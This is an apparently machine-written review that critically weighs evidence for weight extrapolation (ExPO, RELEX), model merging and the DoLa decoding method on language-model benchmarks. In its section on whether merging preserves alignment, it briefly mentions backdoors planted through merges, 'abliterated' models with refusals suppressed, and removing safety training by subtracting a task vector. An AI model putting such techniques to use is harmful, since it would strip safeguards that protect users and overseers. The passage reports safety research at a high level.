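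Zheng and colleagues also ran the models on six tests with known answers. ExPO barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in many subjects. They fell slightly for nine models and never moved by more than 0.8 points. On the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, all twelve models improved, by an average of 2.0 points. Results varied widely on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The two Zephyr models more than doubled their scores, from 14.0 to 28.3 and from 11.4 to 27.3, while six of the other ten got worse. llama3-8b-iter fell the most, from 67.3 to 59.6, even though its MT-Bench score rose. Without the Zephyr models, GSM8K scores fell by an average of 0.8 points, which a user who chose α by reward score alone would not have expected.

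### Is undertraining the right explanation?

To test whether ExPO makes up for missing training, Zheng and colleagues trained one SFT checkpoint with DPO on different fractions of UltraFeedback and extrapolated each resulting model. They allowed much larger values of α for the models trained on little data.

| Preference data used | Best α | Raw win rate | Change | Length-controlled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
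| 5% | 25 | 5.0 → 11.5 | +6.5 | 9.1 → 14.7 | +5.6 |
| 10% | 8 | 5.9 → 17.9 | +12.0 | 10.4 → 16.3 | +5.8 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 8.6 → 22.7 | +14.2 | 12.9 → 21.3 | +8.4 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 12.1 → 17.7 | +5.6 | 14.6 → 16.6 | +2.0 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 14.7 → 18.0 | +3.3 | 17.3 → 20.2 | +2.8 |

The three models trained on 5% to 20% of the data gained more than the two trained on 40% or all of it, as the argument implies. But the gain was largest at 20%, not at 5%. Zheng and colleagues think that 5% or 10% of the data is too little to give an accurate direction. The best values of α fit the argument better. Converted back into γ, they imply that training had gone about 4%, 11%, 29%, 67% and 77% of the way, rising with the amount of data. The model trained on 20% of the data even overtook the one trained on all of it after extrapolation, with a length-controlled win rate of 21.3% against 17.3%. These are single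 training runs, so the exact ranking is weak evidence.

ExPO used 1,000 extra instructions to choose α, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether the ordinary models would benefit as much from further training on those instructions, with preference labels included. For the model trained on 20% of the data, this raised the reward score from 4.37 to 4.46, while ExPO raised it to 6.08. Using a higher learning rate or more passes over the same 20% of the data also fell short of ExPO, and the resulting models gained less from extrapolation afterwards.

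The 40% model fits the theory less well, since its length-controlled gain was smaller than the fully trained model's. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had learned to equate length with quality. Even a very small α made its answers much longer, but its reward scores soon stopped improving. Undertraining is therefore only part of the explanation, because extrapolation also depends on a good training direction, and more training can make that direction worse.

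Extrapolation didn't help with pairs of checkpoints that don't meet ExPO's conditions. Extrapolating from a Mistral base model through its instruction-tuned version lowered the reward score, and extrapolating between two instruction-tuned Mistral models with different base models produced a model that collapsed. Two successive releases of OpenChat, and two of Google's Gemma, gave no improvement. These failures serve as a rough matched control because they show that extrapolating between two related models isn't enough by itself. Moving the weights the same distance in a random direction would have been a cleaner test.

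### Extrapolating supervised fine-tuning

The failure with a base model and its instruction-tuned version conflicts with the results of Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Extrapolation Merging*. They fine-tuned four base models on 52,000 instructions, extrapolated from each base model through its SFT checkpoints, and then merged the two best extrapolated models. Extrapolation alone raised the average over five benchmarks for seven of the eight checkpoints. The largest gain was for a Qwen2-7B checkpoint, from 67.60 to 70.92.

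Almost all of that gain comes from GSM8K, where the model's score rose from 41.62 to 58.26. That rise accounts for the full 3.3 points, and the changes on the other four benchmarks cancel out. Similarly, almost all of the gain for one Qwen1.5-14B checkpoint comes from Chinese college entrance exam questions, and for one Llama-3-8B checkpoint it comes from the coding test HumanEval. The Qwen2-7B base model also had a strangely low GSM8K score of 22.29, compared with 56.03 for the Llama-3-8B base model, which was much weaker at coding. The Qwen2-7B base model may have been solving problems but giving answers in a format the scoring software couldn't parse, in which case extrapolation would have improved its formatting more than its mathematics.

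Selection also inflates the results. Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoints, the value of α and the merging proportions using the same benchmarks on which they reported the final scores. When five values of α are tried for each checkpoint, the best average will usually beat the starting point slightly by luck alone.

Even so, the two papers conflict less than they seem to. Lin and colleagues found that extrapolation amplified the effect of fine-tuning, whether good or bad, though it improved scores only up to a point. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B beat its base model on HumanEval, and extrapolation added up to 2.44 points. On GSM8K and another coding test, it did worse than its base model, and every extrapolation lowered its score further. This is what we would expect from applying the first-order argument to each benchmark separately. Zheng and colleagues had used a reward model to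 rate open-ended answers and tested a single Mistral pair, which its developer had presumably trained more thoroughly than Lin and colleagues trained theirs.

Tao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation more carefully in *EpiCoDe*, a paper on combining it with contrastive decoding. They fine-tuned four models for two epochs (passes through the data) on Chinese legal questions, mathematics or logic puzzles, and extrapolated from the first epoch's checkpoint through the second's. They chose the step size on separate validation questions, repeated every experiment with ten random seeds, and also reported the second-epoch model's results without extrapolation.

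| Model | After two epochs | With extrapolation | Gain | Runs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek-7B-Chat | 49.76 | 50.48 | +0.72 | 24 of 30 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 52.17 | 53.12 | +0.95 | 24 of 30 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 64.27 | 64.95 | +0.68 | 24 of 30 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 54.68 | 55.77 | +1.09 | 30 of 30 |

The gains were small but consistent, and scores improved in 102 of 120 runs. The gains were largest on the legal questions that needed the longest reasoning, except with Llama. Tao and colleagues had no reason to exaggerate how well extrapolation works on its own, since their combined method had to beat it, though they did need it to work as part of that method. They tuned on separate questions and repeated every run, so their figure of about one point is a better guide to what extrapolation adds at this stage than the three points Lin and colleagues found for Qwen2-7B.

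### Extrapolating reinforcement learning on mathematics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. Wordiness earns no extra credit on these tasks, so they avoid the bias of judges that favor long answers. RLVR runs are also long and expensive, so a method that could skip most of the training steps would save a lot of money.

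Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found a reason to expect extrapolation to work here. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over the training steps. In their main run, the line explained more than 70% of the variation for over 70% of the weights, and results were similar across different models and training algorithms. In a supervised fine-tuning run, the line explained only 43% of the variation for the median weight. They attribute the difference to noise. In their account, RLVR gives every token in a solution the same credit, based only on the final answer, so the effects of individual tokens largely cancel and a steady common direction remains. When they added artificial noise to supervised fine-tuning, the median rose to 58%, but it fell again when the noise was too strong.

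Wang and colleagues then extrapolated from the weights at steps 0 and 300 and tested the results on AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition. Accuracy rose to a peak near step 900, an α of 2 in ExPO's notation, and then fell. The curve has the shape expected from the one-weight example, but they attribute the decline to estimation errors instead. Two checkpoints give only a rough estimate of each weight's slope, and extrapolating further multiplies the errors. These errors could therefore make a model worse well before it passes the best point on the original line.

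To limit the drift, they alternated stretches of real training with stretches of extrapolation. This method is no longer training-free, but the comparison with ordinary training is fair because both models get the same number of real training steps. Adding extrapolation raised the average score on three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark from 42.1% to 43.8% at 200 steps, and from 45.9% to 46.8% at 1,200. Mathematics scores improved at all four training lengths tested, but ordinary training was slightly better on the coding benchmark at two of them.

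Wang and colleagues also extrapolated the models' logits instead of their weights, and the average on the same four benchmarks rose from 44.8% to 46.7%. However, the ordinary model in that comparison scored 17.9% on coding, compared with 27% to 29% in the experiment with alternating training, so part of the gain may come from a weak starting point.

### ExPO as a baseline for RELEX

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared ExPO with their own method, RELEX, on mathematics in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*. ExPO draws a line through two checkpoints, while RELEX uses every checkpoint in an early stretch of training. For each block of weights, RELEX finds the single direction that accounts for most of the movement so far and discards movement in all other directions as noise. It then measures how far the block has moved in that direction at each step, fits a straight line to those distances,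 and extends the line to a later step.

Wei and colleagues trained three Qwen models for 500 steps and gave the extrapolation methods only the first 15% or 20% of the run. The first number in each cell is accuracy on MATH, a set of competition-style problems like those used in training. The second is the average over MATH and five harder tests.

| Model | Training seen | Base model | ExPO | RELEX | Full training |
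|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 48.2 / 19.1 | 67.7 / 27.2 | 71.6 / 30.0 | 71.5 / 28.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15% | 64.0 / 26.2 | 82.7 / 39.8 | 85.6 / 43.0 | 85.5 / 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 20% | 73.9 / 30.8 | 85.5 / 41.7 | 87.4 / 46.2 | 88.5 / 47.1 |

ExPO reaches between 79% and 87% of full training's improvement on MATH, a new task for the method. However, the table doesn't include the early checkpoint's score before extrapolation, so we can't tell how much of that improvement came from ExPO. Models often improve fastest at the start of training, so the early checkpoint may already have had most of the gain.

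Another of Wei and colleagues' experiments suggests that ExPO added little to the training that came before it, at least for the smallest model. When RELEX used the first 75 steps to predict step 100, a short extrapolation, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 67.8, almost the same as ExPO's 67.7. Qwen3-4B scored 79.6 with the same short prediction, about three points below ExPO, so ExPO may have added something there. Without the missing score, the contribution of extrapolation can't be separated from that of the earlier training.

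The comparison may also be unfair to ExPO. Wei and colleagues don't report the α they used. They also tested Weight Extrapolation, which extends a line through two checkpoints as ExPO does but chooses the distance based on a target training step. Weight Extrapolation beat ExPO on MATH for all three models, scoring 70.4 against 67.7 on the smallest. If both methods start from the base model, their formulas differ only in the choice of α, and a better α might have closed much of the gap between ExPO and RELEX.

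RELEX is sensitive to its settings. On Qwen3-4B, using 125 observed steps instead of 75 lowered the predicted step-500 model's MATH score from 85.6% to 83.7%, although more data should have given a better estimate. Extrapolating too far can also leave a model much worse than it was before training. When RELEX predicted step 1,000 from the first 50 steps, Qwen3-8B scored 22.7% on MATH, down from 73.9% before any training. Wei and colleagues advise checking the settings separately for each model family, which offsets some of the computation RELEX saves.

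The predicted models also don't closely resemble the ones that training would have produced. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the predicted change in weights by step 500 was 2.7 times as large as the real one. The average cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.35, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Even so, the predicted and trained models had almost equal scores. Many different sets of weights seem to work equally well, which may be why such a crude method works at all.

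None of these four later papers tested ExPO on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues leave open whether weights also move in straight lines under RLHF, where the reward comes from a learned model, or in training on open-ended text. Success on mathematics therefore can't confirm the two-point gain on chat answers.

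## Do merged models keep their gains on benchmarks they were not selected on?

Like weight extrapolation, model merging needs no further training, so one person can make dozens of merges and publish only the best. In 2023 and 2024, merged models rose to the top of a public leaderboard. A winning merge may be a better model, or it may have been lucky on the questions used to select it. Testing the winner on other questions helps distinguish these cases, as does testing merges that were not selected for their scores.

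### Four merging methods

The common methods all start from several models that developers have fine-tuned from one base model. Let θ0 be the base model's weights and θ1 to θN the weights of the N fine-tuned models. Simple averaging takes the mean:

merged weights = (θ1 + θ2 + … + θN) / N

Task arithmetic works with the change that fine-tuning made to each model, τi = θi − θ0, known as a task vector. It adds up the task vectors, multiplies the sum by a strength λ and adds the result to the base model:

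merged weights = θ0 + λ(τ1 + τ2 + … + τN)

Setting λ = 1/N is the same as averaging the models. A larger λ keeps more of what each model learned but moves the merged model further from the base model.

TIES is meant to keep the models' changes from cancelling each other out. It first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign, multiplies the average by λ and adds the result to the base model.

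DARE sets a random fraction *p* of the entries in each task vector to zero and divides the rest by 1 − *p*, so the expected change stays the same. The reasoning is that fine-tuning changes are so redundant that a model can lose most of them. Users then merge the vectors using task arithmetic or TIES.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model. One fine-tuned model has raised it by 0.06 and another has lowered it by 0.02. If λ is 1 and both changes survive the trimming in TIES, the methods give these results:

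| Method | Change | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (0.06 − 0.02) / 2 = +0.02 | 0.52 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.06 − 0.02 = +0.04 | 0.54 |
| TIES | +0.06 (ignores the −0.02) | 0.56 |
| DARE with task arithmetic, *p* = 0.5 | 0, +0.12, −0.04 or +0.08, equally likely | 0.50, 0.62, 0.46 or 0.58 |

The four changes DARE can make to a weight average +0.04, the same as the change from task arithmetic, but any single weight can end up far from that average. TIES applies the first model's full change and discards the second's. Whether this is better than a compromise between the two depends on whether conflicting signs cause merges to fail.

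### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks: MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, ARC (science questions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (both common sense). A merged model has the same structure as its parents, so anyone could download a high-ranking merge and merge it again. Many contributors did this, largely by trial and error.

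Hu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Model Kinship for Merging Large Language Models*, reconstructed the family tree of one of the top merged models, YamshadowExperiment28-7B. Over one line of 14 successive merges, the leaderboard average rose from 73.63 to 76.86. Only one of the 14 merges scored more than a point above the average of its parents. For the last six, the gain over the parents' average ranged from −0.02 to +0.25, and by then the parents had become nearly identical.

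Their wider sample includes 37 merges of two models each. Of these, 23 scored above their parents' average, but only three did so by more than a point. The worst scored 5.96 points below its parents' average.

Even these small gains overstate the benefit of merging, because they are measured against the parents' average and a user could have kept the better parent. If the parents score 70 and 76 and the merged model scores 74, the gain is 1 point, but the merged model is 2 points worse than the better parent. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, a merged model with a gain of 1.09 scored 0.13 points below the best model available before the merge.

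Contributors could also choose which models to merge by looking at the same six scores that the leaderboard then used to rank the result. Contamination may have made this worse. If an ancestor model was trained on benchmark questions, its descendants could inherit the memorised answers, and readers couldn't tell these from real ability by looking at a list of merge gains. Hu and colleagues don't attribute the gains to contamination, but they caution that noise or user bias may affect the leaderboard's data.

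### How much can selection add?

Suppose someone tests 20 equally good merges on a benchmark where each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, which is about right for 1,000 questions. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be 1.87 standard errors, or 2.8 points, above the mean by chance alone. That lead should disappear on a new benchmark.

| Equally good merges tested | Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | In points |
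|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If six benchmarks each have an independent error of 1.5 points, the standard error of their average is 1.5/√6, or 0.6 points. The best of 20 would still appear 1.1 points better than the rest, which is more than almost any merge gained in the leaderboard's family trees.

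The real effect was probably smaller. Some of the six benchmarks have many thousands of questions, which reduces random error in the scores. Related merges also tend to get the same questions right, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two merges' errors is 0.75, the expected lead is half what it would be with independent errors. Some merges are truly better than others, and if true quality varies as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's lead should remain on a retest.

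In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the best random merge scored well above the typical one. They started with three models based on Mistral-7B and tested merges on TruthfulQA, Winogrande and GSM8K. Random merging produced 12 models with average scores from 55.39 to 68.55. They report only the highest score for random merging, but the mean was 63.3, and only four of the 12 beat the best starting model, which scored 66.28. Always merging the top scorers reached 68.72, and Hu and colleagues' own strategy, which also seeks out dissimilar parents, reached 69.13. Luck could explain the small differences between the three strategies, since the same three benchmarks were used both to find the best merges and to report their scores.

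Tuning strength settings on a benchmark creates the same problem. In *Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models*, Heyrani Nobari, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues (2025) used recommended or default values because searching for the best settings on each benchmark "would essentially be over-fitting on benchmarks".

### Merges that nobody selected

Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, largely avoided the selection problem by randomly choosing which models to merge. They used 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models, two Llama 3 and two Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They merged random groups of two, four, six, eight and ten versions, drawing 15 groups of each size, and reported the average result on 16 benchmarks. They also reported results for a single merge of all 12. The table gives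 their results for task arithmetic, averaged over the four base models.

| Models merged | Share that beat the base model | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 points |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

The typical fine-tuned model scored worse than its base model, but merges of six or more always scored better. The random groups overlap heavily, so these merges represent fewer independent successes than their number suggests. Still, merges of 12 models beat all four base models, by 0.74 to 1.56 points, and nobody had picked the merges for their scores, so a gain of about one point looks real.

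The newer methods did worse. With 12 models merged, TIES and Model Stock each gained 0.13 points on average. Model Stock moves only part of the way from the base model's weights to the average of the 12 models' weights. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which rearrange the main directions of the weight changes, lost 2.36 and 5.36 points, respectively.

The winning version of task arithmetic was simple averaging, because Hitit and colleagues set λ to 1 and used a software option that divides the sum of the task vectors by their number. Without that division, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. They think the averaged version was stable because the 12 task vectors point in nearly unrelated directions and so mostly cancel out, which keeps the merge close to the base model. TIES is designed to remove much of this cancellation. Its accuracy fell as λ rose, so Hitit and colleagues ran it at 0.1, which leaves the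 base model almost unchanged. They chose these λ values using the same 16 benchmarks, but that can hardly explain averaging's success, because its accuracy was about the same for any λ from 0.1 to 1.9.

Hitit and colleagues also conclude that merges usually beat the best individual model, by as much as 1.72 points for Qwen3-4B. That comparison can't be right as printed, because the same table shows 75% of the individual Qwen3-4B models scoring above the supposed best one. A quarter of the individual models also beat the base model, and the 12-model merge beat the base by only 0.88 points, so its real lead over the best individual model must be less than 0.88 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, no merge of four or more models matched the best individual model, even in their own table.

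A merge chosen for its score on one benchmark can perform worse than the base model on average. Merging all 12 versions of Llama-3.2-3B using the Iso-C method produced the largest improvement on any task, 13.07% on PROST, a test of physical reasoning. But the merged model's average over the 16 benchmarks was 2.48 points below the base model's.

Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, tested whether a merged model can combine its parents' skills. They argue that this is a better reason to merge than keeping the original skills, because someone who needs only those can keep the original models. They trained five language models, each on a different task in a different language, then merged them and tested the result on pairings of task and language that no parent had learned, such as a task learned in English but tested in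 German. They also tested image models on unfamiliar pairings of subject and style, such as sketches of fruit when the fruit model had seen only photographs.

One comparison tested eight merging methods on the parent models' own tasks and on new combinations of those tasks. For image classification, methods that did well on the original tasks also did well on new combinations. For language, the relationship was reversed, so choosing a merge by its scores on the original tasks would tend to select one that was worse on new combinations. Merging more models generally lowered performance on the original tasks but raised it on new combinations.

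In their 2026 survey, Song and Zheng cite Tam and colleagues' work as evidence that reported gains shrink or fail to transfer under realistic tests. Tam and colleagues summarize their results more favourably, because generalization improved as they merged more models. Their test isn't fully independent, since two of them helped develop TIES. They also used only one base model for each kind of task.

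### Why some merges collapse

A small average change can also hide a complete failure on one task. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of eight base models separately on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE collection. They merged each base model's eight specialists using five methods and measured how much of each specialist's accuracy the merged model lost. With simple averaging, the mean loss ranged from 13.7% to 29.0% across the base models.

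A repeat of the test used 25 random groups of eight specialist models that third parties had trained from Mistral-7B. In about two thirds of the groups, the score on at least one task fell by more than 30% from the original. Performance stayed within 10% of the originals in only one group.

These tests are stricter than Hitit and colleagues' because they compare the merged model with a specialist on every task instead of with a general base model. But the losses were very uneven. For Qwen2.5-14B, averaging lowered accuracy on film-review sentiment from 97.1% to 95.1%, and on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to, from 84.5% to 12.7%.

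WNLI has only two possible answers, so a model that had only lost the skill should score about 50%. A score of 12.7% suggests that the merged model was consistently giving the opposite label, perhaps because another specialist had learned to label its answers the other way round. DARE scored 0% with Qwen2.5-7B on two other two-answer tasks, which suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected format. Some of the collapse may be a problem with labels and formatting that a better prompt could fix.

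Cao and colleagues conclude that failure depends on the tasks and not on the merging method. The effect of the tasks is well supported, since the same few did badly under almost every method. But ruling out the method is too strong, because with Llama-3.1-8B, DARE lost an average of 66.1% while simple averaging lost 22.0%.

Cao and colleagues' most useful experiment tested the idea behind TIES, that merging works less well when models have changed the same weights in opposite directions. They merged all 28 pairs of the eight Qwen2.5-3B specialists and checked what predicted the loss. The share of weights that two models had changed in opposite directions wasn't a significant predictor for any of the five methods, though they acknowledge that 28 pairs are too few to rule out a weak relationship. The distance between the two models' last-layer activations on the same inputs was a significant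 predictor for every method except DARE.

There is a simple geometric reason to expect this. If two specialist models' activations for some input are a distance Δ apart, any merged model's activations must be at least Δ/2 from at least one of them. The further apart the specialists are, the more a merge must distort at least one. This applies to every merging method, but it doesn't show how much distortion in the activations a task can tolerate before accuracy suffers.

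In one group, a single task lost 70.8% under TIES. Cao and colleagues used the distances to choose two more compatible tasks and tried each in its place, which reduced the group's worst loss to 17.8% and 19.1%. This approach only helps people who can do without the original task.

Merging models from different fields does not always hurt performance. When Hitit and colleagues merged three mathematics models with three medical ones, the result did about as well in each field as a merge of that field's models alone. This held for nearly all the merging methods they tried.

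### Larger models and better base models

The most favourable evidence comes from Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*. They used Google's PaLM-2 in four sizes, from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters, and an instruction-tuned version of each. They trained specialist models for eight kinds of task, then merged two, four, six or eight of them at a time with four methods. They drew the specialists at random three times for each setting, which gave 384 merges in total.

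Each merge's score is its performance as a fraction of the specialists' performance. With the 8-billion-parameter pretrained model, the score fell from 0.66 for two specialists to 0.39 for eight. With the instruction-tuned version, it fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. Larger models also merged better, with a few exceptions, and the largest instruction-tuned merges did nearly as well as the specialists.

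Yadav and colleagues tested merged models on four kinds of task that no specialist had trained on, and most merges beat the base model. With the two largest instruction-tuned models, merges of more than six specialists also beat a single model trained on all eight original kinds of task together. This is strong evidence that merging helps beyond the original tasks, because the researchers hadn't used the new tasks to choose what to merge.

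At 64 billion parameters, all four methods performed about equally well on the instruction-tuned model, so TIES had no advantage over averaging. This finding went against Yadav's interest, because he also led the paper that introduced TIES. It agrees with what Hitit and colleagues found on much smaller models.

The benefit of size is less certain. In Cao and colleagues' results, the average loss for simple averaging shrank from 29.0% to 20.0% as T5 models grew, but it rose from 13.7% to 19.0% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models. Most of that rise comes from the odd results on WNLI. Without that task, the losses for the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models are 8.8%, 9.2% and 9.6%, so size made almost no difference. These models are all much smaller than the largest PaLM-2, and the advantage may appear only at larger scales or with instruction-tuned models.

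### Does merging preserve alignment?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns knowledge and reasoning. A merged model can keep both and still lose the behaviour that preference training was meant to instil, and an average score may not reveal the loss.

Hu and colleagues' best merge had the highest average score of any model in their experiment, but it scored 13 points lower than one of its ancestors, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA (54.85 versus 68.26). On GSM8K, the merge scored 73.31 and the ancestor 40.03.

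It is also unclear whether Hitit and colleagues' merged models still refuse harmful requests. Each of the four pools of models they merged contained at least one "abliterated" model, which someone had modified to suppress its tendency to refuse requests. Their 16 benchmarks include TruthfulQA but no test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. Averaging might have diluted the effect of that modification or passed it on, and we can't tell which from a one-point gain in accuracy.

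Song and Zheng review research showing that merging can either improve or weaken safety. Averaging models can remove a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, but an attacker can also design a model that plants a backdoor in any merge that includes it. Song and Zheng warn that merged models may behave unsafely in ways the original models didn't and may be more vulnerable to prompts that bypass their safety training. Someone can also use task arithmetic to remove safety training deliberately, by subtracting the task vector that the training produced. SafeMERGE, one of several methods meant to prevent such losses, merges only selected layers.

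The case for merging is stronger when the aim is to balance goals. Preference training often weakens some of a model's other skills, a loss researchers call the alignment tax. Merging the trained model with an earlier version of itself might recover some of those skills. Song and Zheng cite work in which merging a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version gave both better alignment and better-calibrated confidence than the usual trade-off allows. The PAFT method also aims to reduce the tax. It runs supervised fine-tuning and preference training separately on copies of the same starting model, then merges the results.

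Merging can balance two kinds of preference training in the same way. Given one model trained to be helpful and another trained to be harmless, a developer can blend them:

merged weights = (1 − λ)θhelpful + λθharmless

Moving λ from 0 to 1 shifts the balance from helpfulness to harmlessness without retraining. Song and Zheng report that intermediate values often score better than either extreme on combined measures of preference. H3Fusion adds honesty as a third goal.

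The evidence on alignment is weaker than the evidence on capabilities. In discussing alignment, Song and Zheng describe the direction of these effects but not their size, and for most of the methods they cover, the results come from the methods' inventors. A combined preference score can also rise because answers become longer or more agreeable, or because a large gain in helpfulness outweighs a loss of safety. A convincing test would separately report refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and general skills, for merges that were not selected using those same tests.

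### Merging in released models

Some of the largest developers merge models. Yadav and colleagues name Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 as models built partly by merging. Song and Zheng add Kimi k1.5, whose developers merged a model that reasons at length with one that answers briefly, to get good reasoning in fewer words. Cohere merged specialist models to make Command A. According to Hitit and colleagues, Cohere's report indicates that the final model kept much of the specialists' performance in their own fields but didn't surpass them.

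Some of these companies use merging differently from the leaderboard's contributors. Yadav and colleagues distinguish between merging specialists in different tasks and merging versions of one model that differ in their data, settings or stage of training. They cite Llama 3 and Gemma 2 as examples of the second kind. Such versions are usually closely related and do the same job, so their success is little evidence of whether unrelated public models will merge well.

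Adoption shows that experienced teams with much at stake found merging good enough to ship, and they may have checked it on private tests that no leaderboard contributor could see. It doesn't show how much merging contributed, because that would require comparing the released model with an unmerged version. Companies may also merge for reasons other than quality, since separate teams can train specialists in parallel and one merged model is cheaper to run than several. A list of adopters also leaves out the failures, because companies have little reason to announce that they tried merging and gave it up.

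## Does contrasting layers or models make text more truthful?

Unlike merging and extrapolation, contrastive decoding changes only how the software picks each token. The best-known version for truthfulness is DoLa. The 2023 DoLa paper reported a gain of more than 20 points on one TruthfulQA score, but about half of that gain came from how token scores were added up. With the scoring corrected, DoLa produces little or no gain on most other models. An older method that contrasts two models has held up better, but for mathematics, not facts.

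### A strong model and a weak one

Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, wanted to make long texts less repetitive without letting them drift off topic. Small models have both faults more often than large ones, so Li and colleagues scored each token by how much more likely a large "expert" model finds it than a small "amateur" model:

score(*x*) = log p_expert(*x*) − log p_amateur(*x*)

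Used alone, this score fails in two ways. In one of their examples, the expert gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both numbers are negligible, but their ratio is huge, so "NetMessage" outscored every sensible token. A good token can also score too low. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its score is almost zero and worse continuations score higher.

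The plausibility constraint deals with both problems. It keeps a token only if

p_expert(*x*) ≥ α · max p_expert(*w*)

where the maximum runs over all tokens *w* in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1, which discards every token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. After "unic", only "orn" survives, and the method does what greedy decoding would have done.

### How DoLa works

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, adapted the idea to truthfulness and replaced the amateur model with an earlier layer of the same model. A model normally converts only its last layer's vector into token probabilities, but applying the same conversion to an earlier layer gives a rough early prediction. Previous research had suggested that the later layers add much of a model's factual knowledge. If so, a token whose probability rises in the later layers is more likely to be factual than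 one that was already probable in the early layers.

For each new token, DoLa goes through four steps:

1. It converts the vectors of several candidate early layers into token probabilities.
2. It selects the layer M whose prediction differs most from that of the final layer N. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/A) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/A), where A is the average of the two predictions P and Q. It is zero if they are identical.
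3. It gives each token the score log(q_N / q_M), where q_N and q_M are the token's probabilities at the two layers, and discards tokens that fail the plausibility constraint at the final layer.
4. It applies the softmax function to turn the scores back into probabilities.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Washington State is", the vocabulary has only four tokens, and the candidate layers are 16 and 24.

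| Token | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Final layer | Score against layer 16 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.500 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 19% |
| Olympia | 0.100 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 77% |
| located | 0.399 | 0.17 | 0.09 | −1.49 | 4% |
| purple | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.30 | discarded |

The divergence from the final layer is 0.103 for layer 16 and 0.010 for layer 24, so DoLa uses layer 16. "Purple" has the highest score, but DoLa excludes it because its final probability of 0.01 is below the threshold of 0.1 × 0.50. DoLa correctly answers "Olympia", whereas greedy decoding would have answered "Seattle".

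Chuang and colleagues divided each model's layers into two to four ranges and used held-out questions to choose the range that supplied the candidate layers. They tested mainly on four first-generation Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, the only models the released software supports, as Chuang notes in *Code for the paper "DoLa"*. MC2, the share of probability on TruthfulQA's true answers, rose by 13 to 23 points, including from 40.6 to 63.8 for Llama 7B. MC1, which checks whether the designated correct answer ranks first, rose from 25.6 to 32.2 for Llama 7B but changed by no more than 1.2 points for the three larger models. Chuang and colleagues attributed this to MC1 being the noisier score.

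They also ran a matched control on FACTOR, a benchmark in which the model must rate the accurate continuation of a passage above three false ones. Contrasting with a random layer lowered the three larger models' accuracy by 1.5 to 7.8 points, while DoLa raised it by 0.2 to 3.6. For Llama 7B, a random layer also helped, but less than DoLa. So DoLa's rule for selecting the layer does seem to matter on these models.

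### How answer length inflated the score

Chuang and colleagues left out step 4, the softmax, only for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. They disclosed this in an appendix, explaining that the scores were better without it. Llama 7B's MC2 was 63.8 without the softmax and 52.2 with it.

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) explains why the omission helps. To score a prewritten answer, the software adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. These are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. DoLa's raw scores are not log-probabilities and tend to be positive for the tokens in the answers, so an extra token usually raises the total.

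For example, suppose a question has a six-token true answer and a three-token false answer, and the model gives every token in both a log-probability of −0.7 (a probability of about 50%). The table shows how adding the same number to every token's score changes MC2.

| Added to each token | Total for true answer | Total for false answer | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.2 | −2.1 | 11% |
| +1 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 71% |
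| −1 | −10.2 | −5.1 | 0.6% |

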